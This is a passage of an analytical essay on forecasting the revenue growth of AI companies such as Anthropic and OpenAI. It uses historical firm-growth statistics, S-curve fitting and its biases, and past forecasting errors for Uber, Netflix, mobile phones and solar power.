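A missing precedent also matters less when the forecast is only slightly above the old record. If growth rates keep coming from the same distribution, there is an even chance that at least one of the next 2,229 companies will beat the best of the first 2,229. But OpenAI's plan was far above the old records. About one in a thousand of the earlier companies grew 55% to 60% a year.

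### Why "9.5 standard deviations" misleads

OpenAI's planned growth is 9.5 standard deviations above the average for its class. If growth followed a bell curve, the chance of that would be about one in a billion trillion. But the bell curve already fails at half that distance from the average. Among the 18,897 records, it predicts 0.05 with growth of 55% to 60%. There are about 19, nearly 400 times as many.

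Stanley, Amaral and colleagues first described the real shape of the distribution of company growth rates in 1996, in *Scaling behaviour in the growth of companies*. Amaral, Buldyrev and colleagues then examined it in detail in *Scaling behavior in economics*, using data on every listed American manufacturer from 1974 to 1993. They sorted the companies by size, took the logarithm of each one's yearly growth, and plotted the frequency of each value on a logarithmic scale. The plot was shaped like a tent, with a sharp peak and straight sides, whereas a bell curve would have looked like a dome.

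On a tent-shaped distribution, the chance of beating the average by z standard deviations is

½ · e^(−√2 · z)

At five standard deviations this is one in 2,400, compared with one in 3.5 million on a bell curve.

The tent-shaped curve applies to logarithms of growth, and on that scale OpenAI's plan is about 6.7 standard deviations above the mean. Its odds are one in 100 billion under the bell curve and one in 26,000 under the tent, which is millions of times higher. Even if the tent is right, a search of 18,897 records should find fewer than one case on average, so we can't tell from finding none which curve is correct.

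The tails of the tent-shaped distribution may be too thin for one-year growth. Amaral and colleagues found slightly more cases in the tails than it predicts. *The Growth of Business Firms* describes tails that follow a power law, in which doubling the log growth rate makes an outcome only about four times rarer. The tails should be thinner over several years, but Moran, Secchi and Bouchaud (2024), in *Revisiting Granular Models of Firm Growth*, found that they shrink slowly as the period gets longer, so one in 26,000 is only a rough figure.

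Moran and colleagues report that the distribution of growth rates is largely symmetric, so extreme declines are about as common as extreme growth. Someone who cites fat tails to defend a forecast of $1 trillion should also extend the interval downward.

### How size narrows the odds

Amaral and colleagues found that the spread of growth rates shrinks as companies get larger, in proportion to sales raised to the power −0.20. This held for companies with sales from less than $1,000 to more than $100 billion. The spread among companies with sales of $80 billion is 42% as wide as among those with sales of $1 billion. If a large company were a bundle of equal, independent businesses, the exponent would be −0.5 and the spread only 11% as wide.

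Even this slow narrowing has a large effect far from the average. If both distributions are tent-shaped with the same average, one in 24,000 companies with sales of $80 billion would match the growth that one in 100 companies with sales of $1 billion achieves. This is the best statistical argument for doubting that Anthropic can keep up its pace, and it doesn't depend on having found no precedents.

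The argument is weaker for a company that sells mostly one thing. In the models that Moran and colleagues examined, a company's volatility depends on how its sales are divided among its businesses as well as on their total, so a large company with one dominant product can be as volatile as a small one. *The Growth of Business Firms* likewise attributes most extreme growth to companies with one or a few products. Anthropic is such a company, since nearly everything it sells is access to Claude. Moran and colleagues also found that volatility falls even more slowly with size among the very largest companies. But the models failed several of their tests, so it is uncertain how much relying on a single product widens the range of likely growth.

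### Do fast growers keep growing?

If fast growers tend to repeat, a company's recent fast growth should raise its odds of growing fast again. Long runs of fast growth would be very rare if each year's growth were independent of the last. *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates* (Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok, 2003) tested whether fast growth persists, using American listed companies from 1951 to 1998, an average of about 2,900 a year. It counted how many companies had growth per share above the year's median for several years in a row. By chance alone, half would do so for one year, a quarter for two and 3.1% for five.

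They then looked only at companies that had just beaten the median three years running, and asked how many did so for three more.

| Measure | Beat the median five years running | Repeated a three-year run |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% | 22.8% |
| Operating income before depreciation | 3.6% | 15.1% |
| Income before extraordinary items | 3.0% | 12.5% |
| Expected by chance | 3.1% | 12.5% |

Sales growth persists, unlike profit growth. Chan and colleagues suggest that a company can keep sales rising by cutting prices or opening new outlets, while competition erodes profits. Sales growth was more persistent among technology companies, with 8.5% beating the median for five years. The results include only companies that survived, which makes persistence look somewhat stronger than it is.

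This supports forecasting above-average sales growth for a company that has been growing fast, but the test is easy to pass. A company that slowed from 1,000% growth to 15% would still count as persistent, because median one-year sales growth in the sample was about 11%. The fastest growers are better evidence about explosive growth. The fastest 2% of companies grew by more than 122% in a single year, but the cutoff for the fastest 2% over five years was only 40.5% a year, so companies that more than double their sales in one year seldom keep doing so.

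Earlier studies disagreed about ordinary growth too. According to Amaral and colleagues, Singh and Whittington found that a company's growth tended to continue from one year to the next, Hall found no such link, and others suggested that slow growth tends to follow fast growth.

### The nearest cases

A few large companies have come close to the growth that AI companies need. The table gives their reported revenue, starting with the year before each company's surge. Nvidia, which designs the chips that most AI models run on, ends its financial year in January, so its first figure covers the year to January 2023.

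| Revenue, $ billion | Year before | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilead, hepatitis C drugs, from 2013 | 0.1 | 12.4 | 19.1 | 14.8 | 9.1 | 3.7 |
| Gilead, all sales, from 2013 | 11.2 | 24.9 | 32.6 | 30.4 | 26.1 | 22.1 |
| Moderna, from 2020 | 0.8 | 18.5 | 19.3 | 6.8 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Nvidia, from the year to January 2023 | 27.0 | 60.9 | 130.5 | 215.9 | | |

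In December 2013, Gilead began selling Sovaldi, a pill for hepatitis C, at $84,000 for a twelve-week course that cured about nine patients in ten. Many diagnosed patients had been waiting for a better treatment and bought it almost at once. But cured patients no longer needed the drug, and competition from AbbVie forced Gilead to give large discounts from 2015. Gilead's hepatitis C sales fell by 81% in the three years after their peak.

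Moderna's revenue rose 23-fold in 2021 because governments ordered its Covid-19 vaccine in advance. According to Pear VC's *Biotech Behemoths in Review*, the vaccine brought in $18.4 billion in 2022, nearly all of the company's revenue that year. Demand then fell as the pandemic eased, and revenue dropped 83% within two years.

Nvidia's revenue doubled every year, on average, for three years, growing 126%, then 114%, then 65%. Among companies in its starting size class, only 0.5% of the three-year records that Mauboussin and colleagues collected show growth above 45% a year. Nvidia's customers, mainly cloud companies and AI developers, kept buying because each generation of models needed more computing power than the last.

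Over the five years to January 2026, Nvidia grew 67% a year from $16.7 billion. OpenAI's revised plan needed growth of 72.7% a year from about $13 billion, a rate Mauboussin and Callahan had never found in companies anywhere near that size. Nvidia came within six percentage points of that target, which makes the lack of a precedent much weaker evidence against the plan. But Nvidia is not fully independent evidence, because it grew by selling chips to the AI industry. A fall in AI spending would hurt Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic together.

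American factories built fewer than 6,000 aircraft in 1939 and about 96,000 in 1944, growth of about 75% a year for five years. The government paid for nearly all of the increase and cancelled most of its orders in 1945. This was the output of a whole industry, and Axios found no single wartime manufacturer whose revenue had grown like Anthropic's. Still, the usual reference classes leave out this growth because their data begin in 1950.

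Google is the closest match for the earlier stage of AI companies' growth. According to Axios, its revenue rose from about $400 million in 2002 to $6 billion in 2005, and Anthropic's growth in one quarter was nearly four times as large in dollars. Measuring growth in dollars favours the larger company, but Anthropic also grew faster proportionally. Its run rate grew about 80-fold in the 22 months to October 2026, while Google's revenue grew 15-fold in three years.

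Growth ended for different reasons in each case, and Anthropic shares only some of the weaknesses. Its product doesn't remove customers' need for it, as Gilead's did by curing patients, and its customers are not reacting to a temporary emergency. But AI customers can switch to a rival far more easily than patients could in 2014, when Gilead had little competition. Nvidia is the most encouraging precedent, and even its growth rate had nearly halved by the third year.

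### Whether the class itself is changing

Base rates are useful for forecasting only if future companies resemble past ones. FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and Profitability in 2026* (2025) lists successful companies that took less and less time to grow from $1 billion to $100 billion in revenue, which suggests that future companies won't resemble past ones. But the last entry, four years for OpenAI, was a projection to 2027, so it isn't evidence for the trend.

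The list is biased and would show shrinking times even if growth had never sped up. Microsoft passed $1 billion in 1990, so it could have taken up to 35 years and still made the list by 2025. ByteDance passed $1 billion in 2017, so it could appear only if it took eight years or less. Any company that passed $1 billion in 2017 and will need fifteen years is missing. A fair comparison would include every company that reached $1 billion and measure, for each decade, what share reached, say, $10 billion within five years.

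Chan and colleagues' data come closer to a fair test because they include slow-growing companies as well as fast-growing ones. The researchers reported the growth rate at each percentile, both averaged over the whole sample and for the latest period, which ended in 1998.

| Five-year sales growth, per year | Average over the sample | Five years to 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Slowest 2% of all companies | below −18.7% | below −22.7% |
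| Median of all companies | 10.2% | 10.2% |
| Fastest 2% of all companies | above 40.5% | above 56.3% |
| Fastest 2% of large companies | above 27.9% | above 32.5% |

The median growth rate didn't change, but the rates at both extremes spread out, which fits the idea that software and other intangible assets produce bigger winners and losers. The evidence is weaker because the number of listed companies had grown from 359 to about 6,800, with many of the newcomers probably small and volatile, and because the last period falls in the internet boom. Among large companies, the fastest growth rates changed much less, and over ten years they didn't change at all. The range of growth rates is probably widening, but far too slowly to make 108% a year ordinary.

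### What would settle the dispute

The most useful evidence would be a reference class built on growth as well as size. Mauboussin and Callahan sorted companies by sales alone. A researcher could instead find every company, including private and foreign ones, that more than doubled its revenue in a year from a base above $1 billion, and record what happened next. If there were 50 such companies and all had slowed below 50% growth within three years, the rule of three would put the chance of an exception below about 6%. That would be far better evidence than finding no precedent among 18,897 records, most of them from companies with ordinary growth.

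Anthropic's own results can also overturn a low starting estimate fairly quickly. Suppose a forecaster starts with odds of one in 1,000 that a company is an exceptional kind that grows by more than 122% in half of all years. Ordinary companies grow that fast in about 2% of years, so each year of such growth multiplies the odds by 25. The probability that the company is exceptional is then 2.4% after one such year, 38% after two and 94% after three.

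The calculation leaves out companies with temporary surges. This matters because Moderna's revenue grew more than 122% in both 2020 and 2021 and then stopped growing. Anthropic has also had two years of very fast growth. Its run rate rose ninefold in 2025, and Sacra reports that its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 1,206% above the same months of 2025. A third such year would be much harder to explain as a temporary surge.

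The two sides mostly agree about the coming year but disagree about later ones. If third-quarter revenue is 45% higher in 2027 than in 2026, it will be $98 billion annualised, only a little over a fifth above the October run rate. Growth of 45% a year for three years, before inflation, would take annualised revenue from $67.8 billion to about $207 billion in the third quarter of 2029. No company with sales above $50 billion grew that fast in the 2,152 three-year records that Mauboussin and colleagues collected. Anthropic's reported goal of nearly $200 billion by the end of the decade is just within the historical record, but forecasts well above it are not.

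## Whether the ceiling can be known before growth slows

The record of past companies gives odds on how fast Anthropic can grow, but no reason for its revenue to stop at any particular level. S-curve and market-size forecasts include an estimate of that level, the ceiling, and can be no better than that estimate. A forecaster can estimate the ceiling by fitting a curve to the company's own sales, or by counting possible buyers and estimating what they might spend.

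### Curves that are identical until half the ceiling

In the logistic equation, growth slows because of the factor 1 − y/L. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, replaced that factor with a general one, H(y):

y′ = k · H(y) · y

H is the damping function. It is 1 when y is close to zero and falls to 0 at the ceiling, L. In a logistic curve it falls in a straight line all the way, but real growth need not slow that evenly. Sandberg and colleagues considered this alternative:

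H(y) = min(1, 2 − 2y/L)

H is the smaller of 1 and 2 − 2y/L, where L is the ceiling. When y is below half the ceiling, 2 − 2y/L is more than 1, so H equals 1 and the equation becomes y′ = k · y, which does not depend on L. Curves in this family with the same starting point and growth constant therefore follow the same exponential until each reaches half its own ceiling, and even unlimited perfect data from before that point could not distinguish a low ceiling from a high one.

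Two hypothetical companies both triple their revenue every year, but one has a ceiling of $100 billion and the other $1 trillion.

| Years after reaching $50 billion | Ceiling of $100 billion | Ceiling of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| 1 | $90 billion | $150 billion |
| 2 | $99 billion | $450 billion |
| 3 | $100 billion | $880 billion |

The two companies' accounts are identical up to $50 billion. A year later, one company is 1.7 times as large as the other, and after three years it is almost nine times as large.

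The example assumes that growth is unaffected until exactly half the buyers have bought, which is true of few markets. A logistic curve slows slightly from the start, so three exact readings are enough to calculate k, L and the date of the midpoint. But the early slowing is small compared with monthly shocks. For a company growing as Anthropic did in early 2026, reaching 5% of the ceiling would lower the monthly log growth rate of 0.38 by only 0.02, while Anthropic's month-to-month shocks had a standard deviation of about 0.17.

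Assuming a logistic curve doesn't solve the problem either, because the definite ceiling it produces comes from the assumption. Sandberg and colleagues call this "spurious certainty". They also give a more natural example than the curve with a corner in it, a simulated epidemic in which a tenth of the people differed from the rest in immunity and incubation time. Two versions with quite different settings produced the same case counts for 18 days and then diverged sharply. A new product's growth can follow the same pattern if its first customers are unlike its later ones. For example, programmers' spending on AI agents may contain no information about how much accountants will eventually spend.

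Information about an S-curve's ceiling comes mostly after the midpoint. Sandberg and colleagues cite work by Daly and colleagues, who calculated how strongly each parameter of the curve affects the data at each stage. Early on, the growth constant has a large effect and the ceiling has almost none. After the midpoint, the reverse is true.

### Midpoints that follow the forecaster

Fitted ceilings mostly don't scatter evenly above and below the truth, although one might expect them to if early data contained no information about the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues repeatedly fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic as it progressed. The estimated midpoint stayed close to the day of each forecast until the real midpoint arrived on about day 20.

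They suggest that this is because someone who knows only the current level, y, has nothing else to set the scale, so a neutral guess for the ceiling is about 2y. A logistic curve's midpoint is at half its ceiling, so this guess puts the midpoint at today. They advise treating a ceiling fitted before the midpoint as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that growth started slowing sharply at a very low level.

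Forecasts of peak oil have erred this way for decades. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that American oil production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. Forecasters have since published many dates for the world peak, often only a few years ahead, while production has kept rising. Oil should be an easy case, because there is plenty of data and the amount in the ground is finite. Some of these forecasters did not fit an S-curve, so curve fitting can't explain all of the errors.

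Forecasters made the same error during the COVID-19 pandemic, and it became apparent much faster. One group predicted in July 2020 that the epidemic would peak that October and infect 14.12 million people worldwide. By September 2021 the count was at least ten times as high. Theodore Modis, a physicist who has fitted S-curves since the 1980s, fitted two of them to daily infections in most American states between March and July 2020. In his entry in Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), *Forecasting*, he interpreted the plateaus as the number of infections that American society was willing to tolerate at the time. By January 2021, daily cases in the country were more than three times as high as in July.

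In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, Modis (2007) writes that any fitting program will flatten the curve as early and as low as its constraints allow, and that noisier data make this bias worse. His remedy is to run several fits with different weights on the data and keep the one with the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later.

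Company revenue is a harder test. Modis also fitted S-curves to Microsoft's inflation-adjusted revenue. He preferred the curve for cumulative revenue, and thought Microsoft could well have already earned half of all the revenue it ever would. Yearly revenue on such a curve is highest at the halfway point, so it should have been near its peak in 2007 and then declined. Instead it grew from $51 billion in the year to June 2007 to $282 billion in the year to June 2025, or roughly $184 billion in 2007 dollars. Modis had made an exception for a change so large that Microsoft became, in effect, a different species. Cloud computing may qualify, but allowing that exception makes the forecast very hard to prove wrong.

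### How far too low

Marketing researchers have measured the bias for the Bass model, where the ceiling is the number of people who will ever buy. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, noted that the fitted ceiling in published studies was often close to the number of people who had bought by the latest period. They refitted the model to twelve innovations, progressively adding later observations. When the observed number of buyers rose 10%, the fitted ceiling rose about 5%, the imitation coefficient q fell 10% and the innovation coefficient p rose 15%. At that rate, a doubling of customers raises the estimated ceiling by more than 40%, even if the market has not changed.

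Estimates can drift even when the Bass model is right. When the model was fitted to sales simulated from a Bass process with known parameters, its estimates drifted about as much as they had for the real products. In conditions typical of marketing studies, the fitted ceiling could be 20% too low and the imitation parameter q 30% too high. The bias shrank with more data points, with less noise and as sales got closer to the true ceiling. For six innovations, adding parameters to make the model more flexible made the estimates drift more.

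The error does not always go in the same direction. Bemmaor and Lee (2002), in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, found opposite patterns depending on whether the diffusion curve leans left or right. Fits to very early data can also be far too high. Tátrai and Várallyay (2020), in *COVID-19 epidemic outcome predictions based on logistic fitting*, took places where the first wave had finished and refitted the curve to the first 10 days of data, then the first 11, and so on. When the fitted total was far more than three times the current count, it was usually too high, by a factor of 5 to 30 or more. When it was below twice the current count, it was roughly right, provided that the fit had already passed through its period of extreme overestimates. Those totals covered one wave each, and later waves made even some of the roughly correct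 ones far too low.

### How much of the curve is enough

The most optimistic numbers come from Debecker and Modis (1994), *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*. They ran about 35,000 fits on simulated S-curves with random noise added. If the data covered at least half of the curve and each point was accurate to within 10%, the fitted ceiling was within 20% of the true one with 90% confidence. (Modis's 2007 article gives 40,000 fits and 95% confidence.) The fit gets much better when the data cover more of the curve. *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024) applies the same tables to American oil produced by traditional methods, where the data cover 85% of the curve, and puts the uncertainty in the final total at 2.8%, with 95% confidence.

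All the simulated data came from logistic curves, so the 20% doesn't include the risk that a company's growth follows some other shape. The rule also applies only once a forecaster has data for half the curve, and she can't know whether she does without knowing the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues make this point about a similar rule, that forecasts become reliable once the level passes a third of the ceiling. If her estimate of the ceiling is too low, she will think she has passed that mark when she hasn't.

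Knowing something else about the growth process, such as its growth constant, helps in estimating the ceiling, though less than one might hope. Sandberg and colleagues simulated a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and estimated the ceiling from five noisy points, all before the midpoint. Over 500 repetitions, the average estimate was 0.88, or 1.04 when they supplied the true growth constant. But they had started by assuming that the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2, a range centered on the true value, so both results look better than they would for a forecaster with no idea of the scale.

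S-curves also do poorly for some emerging technologies, where forecasts are most useful. *Beyond S-curves* (Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues, 2022) compared S-curves with ARIMA, a standard statistical method that extrapolates from recent values and recent changes, in forecasting the number of scientific papers in various technical fields. The two had similar errors for most fields, but for a minority of emerging technologies the S-curve's percentage error was about a hundred times larger. The paper recommends ARIMA as simpler and safer.

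### A logistic curve for Anthropic

Anthropic's growth slowed in the summer of 2026, so its figures might already reveal a ceiling. Dividing the logistic equation by y gives

log growth rate = k − (k/L) · y

so the growth rate falls in a straight line as revenue rises and reaches zero at the ceiling. Two points are enough to draw the line. From the end of 2025 to 6 April, Anthropic's log growth rate was 0.376 a month, at an average run rate of about $16 billion. In August and September it was 0.044 a month, at an average of about $68 billion. The rate therefore fell by 0.332 while the run rate rose by about $51.5 billion, or 0.0064 for each extra billion. At that slope the last 0.044 is gone after another $7 billion, which puts the ceiling at about $75 billion.

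According to the curve, Anthropic was 95% of the way to its ceiling on 30 September, when its run rate was $71 billion. The curve gives $72.4 billion for the end of October, but the actual figure was $81 billion, which was already above the ceiling.

The next table keeps the early point and changes only the period that supplies the later one.

| Period for the later point | Log growth rate per month | Average run rate | Fitted ceiling |
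|---|---|---|---|
| 6 April to end of July | 0.20 | $44 billion | $77 billion |
| August and September | 0.044 | $68 billion | $75 billion |
| August to October | 0.073 | $73 billion | $86 billion |
| October alone | 0.132 | $76 billion | $108 billion |

The first two rows agree closely, and a forecaster in early October could easily have taken that as confirmation. One more month of data raised the estimated ceiling to $86 billion. That is only 6% above the latest run rate, which is where Van den Bulte and Lilien's results suggest it would be.

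In the spring the method gave no usable answer, because the fitted ceiling depended on a date that Anthropic didn't publish. On 28 May the company announced, in a sentence that Willison quoted, that its run rate had "crossed $47 billion earlier this month". If that happened on the day of the announcement, the ceiling is $87 billion. If it happened on 15 May, the ceiling is about $320 billion. If it happened before about 12 May, growth had sped up since the winter and the line never falls to zero, so the method gives no ceiling.

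All of these fits use very few points, some of them rounded, leaked or calculated by journalists. The winter figures may also have been a month's sales multiplied by twelve rather than the result of the current 28-day formula, but switching between the two changes a figure by around 2%, which would move the fitted ceiling by only a billion dollars or two. Large customers matter more, because one company's budget decision can visibly change a month's growth. The five biggest accounts brought in 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to FutureSearch.

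Scarce computing capacity is the most serious problem, because a slowdown caused by a shortage is not evidence about demand. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15%, largely because of expensive short-term capacity. If the shortage caused the slowdown, the $75 billion was an estimate of what Anthropic's machines could serve that summer.

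### Uber and the taxi market

A forecaster who can't estimate the ceiling from the growth curve has to use other evidence, as Lilien and colleagues advise for new products. A well-known test of this approach for a fast-growing company began in June 2014, when investors valued the ride-hailing company Uber at $17 billion. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, argued on the website FiveThirtyEight that it was worth about $5.9 billion. He estimated the world's taxi and limousine market at $100 billion a year and assumed it would grow 6% a year, reaching about $180 billion in 2024. He expected Uber to win 10% of that market, or about $18 billion in fares, and keep a fifth of the fares.

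Bill Gurley replied in July in a blog post, *How to Miss By a Mile*. He was a partner at Benchmark, a venture capital firm that had invested in Uber, so he had an interest in a high estimate. He argued that past taxi sales measure what people bought when taxis were expensive and hard to find. If a car arrives within minutes and costs less, people take trips they would otherwise have skipped, and some stop owning cars. He estimated the possible market at $450 billion to $1.3 trillion a year.

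In January 2015 Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, said that the taxi market in San Francisco, the company's home city, had been worth about $140 million a year and that Uber's business there was running at $500 million a year. Later that year Damodaran raised his valuation of Uber to about $23 billion, using a larger estimate of its market.

In 2024, the tenth year of the original forecast, Uber's customers spent $83 billion on rides, 4.6 times what Damodaran's assumptions implied, a log error of +1.5. Rides with Uber and its American rival Lyft came to about $99 billion, as much as Damodaran's figure for the world taxi market in 2014. Gurley was right that the old market was a bad ceiling. But Uber's $83 billion is less than a fifth of the low end of Gurley's own range, so nobody knows whether the market he described exists. Anthropic's $30 trillion claim takes the same argument much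 further.

Companies selling shares have since learned to claim very large markets in their prospectuses. Two such claims from 2019 set ceilings too high to affect a forecast. Uber claimed a market of about $12 trillion, and its total bookings in 2025, including food delivery and freight, were about $193 billion, or 1.6% of that. The office-rental company WeWork claimed $3 trillion. Its revenue in 2022 was $3.2 billion, and it filed for bankruptcy in 2023.

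### Counting people, households and barrels

Outside ceilings have been more accurate when they are based on counts of things that exist in limited numbers, such as households. In 2013 Netflix had about 30 million American subscribers and told investors that it could eventually reach 60 to 90 million. The number of American households made a much higher figure implausible, and the success of the cable channel HBO suggested that a much lower one was too cautious. At the end of 2024 Netflix had 89.6 million subscribers in the United States and Canada together, so the American figure alone was within the range.

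The same household count would have given a poor revenue forecast, because it limited the number of subscribers but not what each would pay. Netflix charged $7.99 a month for its main streaming plan in early 2013, and 90 million subscribers at that price would bring in $8.6 billion a year. By late 2024 the average subscriber in the region paid about $17 a month, which comes to more than $18 billion a year for the same number of subscribers.

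Epidemics have a similar limit, since a disease can't infect more people than there are. In the simplest model, the number infected when immunity stops the spread is P · (1 − 1/R₀), where P is the population and R₀ is the number of people each infected person infects at the start. If R₀ is between 2 and 4, the ceiling is between 50% and 75% of the population, so even this rough range for R₀ gives the ceiling to within a factor of 1.5. Sandberg and colleagues caution that the formula assumes people mix at random, and that early estimates of R₀ for a new disease are poor.

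Hubbert's forecast for American oil used a physical ceiling too. He took geologists' estimates that producers could recover 150 billion or 200 billion barrels, and predicted that production would peak in about 1965 or about 1970. It peaked in 1970. Raising the ceiling by a third moved the predicted peak by only about five years, so he didn't need a very accurate estimate. But the estimates covered only oil that companies could extract with the methods they expected to have. Fracking opened up shale deposits that the estimates had left out, and in 2018 American production passed its 1970 record. His curve has continued to fit production from traditional wells, but not total American production.

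These are famous cases, and people have probably forgotten many failed counts. Still, the pattern makes sense. A household needs only one Netflix subscription, so the number of households limits how many Netflix can sell, but no similar count limits how much a company might spend on AI. Anthropic's possible customers can be counted too, but most of its recent growth has probably come from existing customers spending more.

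## Forecasts that were too low: mobile phones, solar power, electric cars and Nvidia

Ceilings fitted to early data are usually too low, and published forecasts of fast-growing technologies have often been too low as well. Mobile phones, solar power, electric cars and Nvidia's chips all grew more than specialists expected. People remember these cases because the growth was surprising, so these examples can't show how often forecasters are too cautious, but they help explain why it happens.

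### 900,000 mobile phones

The most famous of these forecasts was that the United States would have 900,000 mobile phone subscribers by 2000. It had 109.5 million in December of that year, about 120 times as many, according to the FCC, the American communications regulator.

Most people blame the consultancy McKinsey for the low mobile phone forecast. According to WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility*, McKinsey made the forecast in 1980 for the telephone company AT&T, which then decided that mobile phones had little future. So What?'s *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market* (2024) puts McKinsey's worldwide forecast at 900,000.

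Other accounts do not mention McKinsey. Sheth and Sisodia, two marketing professors writing in the mid-1990s, attributed the number to AT&T's own Bell Labs. A company history, *AT&T Wireless Services, Inc*, traces it to a document AT&T had filed with the FCC, which the cable television entrepreneur Craig McCaw came across in 1981. Neither the filing nor a McKinsey study seems to be public. The AT&T filing has better support as the origin, though McKinsey may have supplied the number in it.

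The method behind the number is also unknown, but Hill (2020), in *#TBT*, recalls that many early forecasters assumed 1% or 2% of the market would sign up. The United States had about 80 million households in 1980, so 1% would have been about 800,000.

That assumption suited the product at the time. A handset cost about $4,000 in the mid-1980s, and the average subscriber paid $197 a month. Before cellular networks, a city and its suburbs could carry only about 40 mobile calls at once, according to *A Brief History of Mobile Communications*, and people such as doctors got priority on long waiting lists. The number of radio channels limited the number of users, so the user count was a poor measure of demand. Better evidence was already available in April 1981, when Fogarty wrote in *Statement of Commissioner Joseph R. Fogarty* (1981) that market tests by the phone company Illinois Bell pointed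 to much more demand than expected.

Phones then got smaller and cheaper, and more people bought them for personal use. Businesses bought 71% of the cellular phones sold in America in 1988, but by 1994 personal users slightly outnumbered business users. RCR Wireless reported that the price per minute fell 64% between 1993 and 2000, while the number of subscribers rose 584%.

Falling prices also made the error in revenue much smaller than the error in subscribers. If the forecast 900,000 subscribers had each paid the 1985 average of $197 a month, the industry would have earned $2.1 billion a year. In 2000 it earned $52.5 billion, 25 times as much, from 120 times as many subscribers.

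### Later forecasts of mobile phones

Forecasters kept underestimating mobile phone growth even after ten years of data. Hill writes that in 1993 analysts expected the American market to reach 25 million subscribers by 1997. It passed that number by February 1995, according to *Telecommunications* (1995), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors.

Kelly, an analyst at the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecoms, gave a reason for such errors in *Forecasting the mobile communications market*. Kelly noted that growth in most consumer markets speeds up once and then slowly declines, but mobile phone growth slowed and then sped up again from early 1993 in almost every country. In Germany the cause was the switch to digital networks, in Hong Kong the release of more radio spectrum, and in the Philippines new competitors that cut prices. A single S-curve fitted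 during the slowdown would have forecast too little growth, as with the pulses in wind and solar power.

By 1995 the best forecasts were much closer. RCR Wireless' *60 Million Plus People Will Subscribe to Cellular by 2000, EMCI Predicts* reported that the consultancy EMCI expected 80 million American users by 2000. The actual number was 1.4 times as high. Extending the trend would have been less accurate. Subscriber numbers had grown 40% to 50% a year for five years, and 45% annual growth from 25 million in February 1995 gives 218 million by the end of 2000, twice the actual number.

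### Solar power and the flat line

Each year the International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes the *World Energy Outlook*, a set of energy scenarios for the coming decades. Auke Hoekstra, a Dutch energy researcher, plotted the solar projections from successive outlooks against the amount installed. The actual amount rises steeply, while each projection starts at the latest actual figure and then stays almost flat.

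Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* examined the 2017 and 2018 outlooks to find out why. Their main projection, the New Policies Scenario, assumed roughly that governments would keep current policies and renew them when they expired. In a second scenario the policies lapsed, and in a third governments adopted stronger ones. By 2040, yearly installations in the third scenario were about double those in the main one. Koomey concluded that the agency treated policy as the main, and perhaps the only, driver of solar power. When policy stayed the same, projected yearly installations stayed at around 100 gigawatts (GW).

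Koomey's main objection is that solar panels get cheaper as manufacturers make more of them. Their cost has fallen 20% to 25% each time total output doubled. The world had about 500 GW of solar power at the end of 2018. Adding 100 GW a year for twenty years would have raised the total to 2,500 GW. That is 2.3 doublings, enough to cut the cost by 40% to 49%. The scenario therefore implied that panels would get that much cheaper without annual sales rising.

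He suspected that the agency's model contained fixed limits on how much solar and wind power a grid could take. He and his colleagues had found such limits in an American government model in the 1990s. Those limits held back wind power in the model even when the researchers added a high carbon tax.

Other forecasts were also too low. According to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*, the research firm Wood Mackenzie expected in 2019 that yearly solar installations would peak at 120 to 125 GW through 2024. The table compares these forecasts with what happened.

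| Forecast | Year forecast | Forecast installations | Actual | Actual ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA main scenario, 2018 | 2025 | about 100 GW | over 600 GW | 6 |
| Wood Mackenzie, 2019 | 2024 | 120–125 GW | about 540 GW | 4.4 |
| BloombergNEF, 2019 | 2021 | 124–157 GW | about 175 GW | 1.1–1.4 |
| IEA, October 2025 | 2025 | nearly 600 GW | over 600 GW | 1.0 |

PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA* gives the 2025 total and reports that installations grew about 12% that year. They had grown an average of about 29% a year since 2018.

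The IEA replies to such criticism that its scenarios show what would follow from stated policy assumptions and are not forecasts. This is a fair defence for part of the error, since governments adopted stronger policies after 2018. But panel costs would have fallen even under the old policies, so the scenario was a poor guide even to what would happen under its own assumptions. Many readers also treat the main scenario as a forecast because the agency doesn't offer one that reaches as far ahead.

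A review of every outlook the agency published from 1993 to 2022, reported by pv magazine, found that projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, while those for solar power were mostly far too low. Total demand changes by a few per cent a year, so assuming that the near future will resemble the present works well.

The IEA does publish forecasts for the next few years, and the latest are again nearly flat. pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025) reports that the agency expects about 3,600 GW of new solar between 2025 and 2030, or around 600 GW a year, with a slight dip between 2026 and 2028 because of slowdowns in China and the United States. TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* reports that the agency's 2025 outlook also includes a Current Policies Scenario in which installations stay near 540 GW a year. Installations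 in 2025 were already higher than that. But the agency's past errors don't prove that these forecasts are too low, because growth has slowed and the agency gives specific reasons for its forecasts.

### Experts against cost trends

Solar forecasters could have started with costs, which follow steadier trends than sales. The relationship that Koomey used is called Wright's law:

cost = first cost × (total output ÷ first total output)^(−w)

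The cost falls by a fraction 1 − 2^(−w) each time output doubles, which is 20% for a w of 0.32 and 25% for a w of 0.42. Moore's law, applied to costs, instead has the cost fall by a fixed percentage each year.

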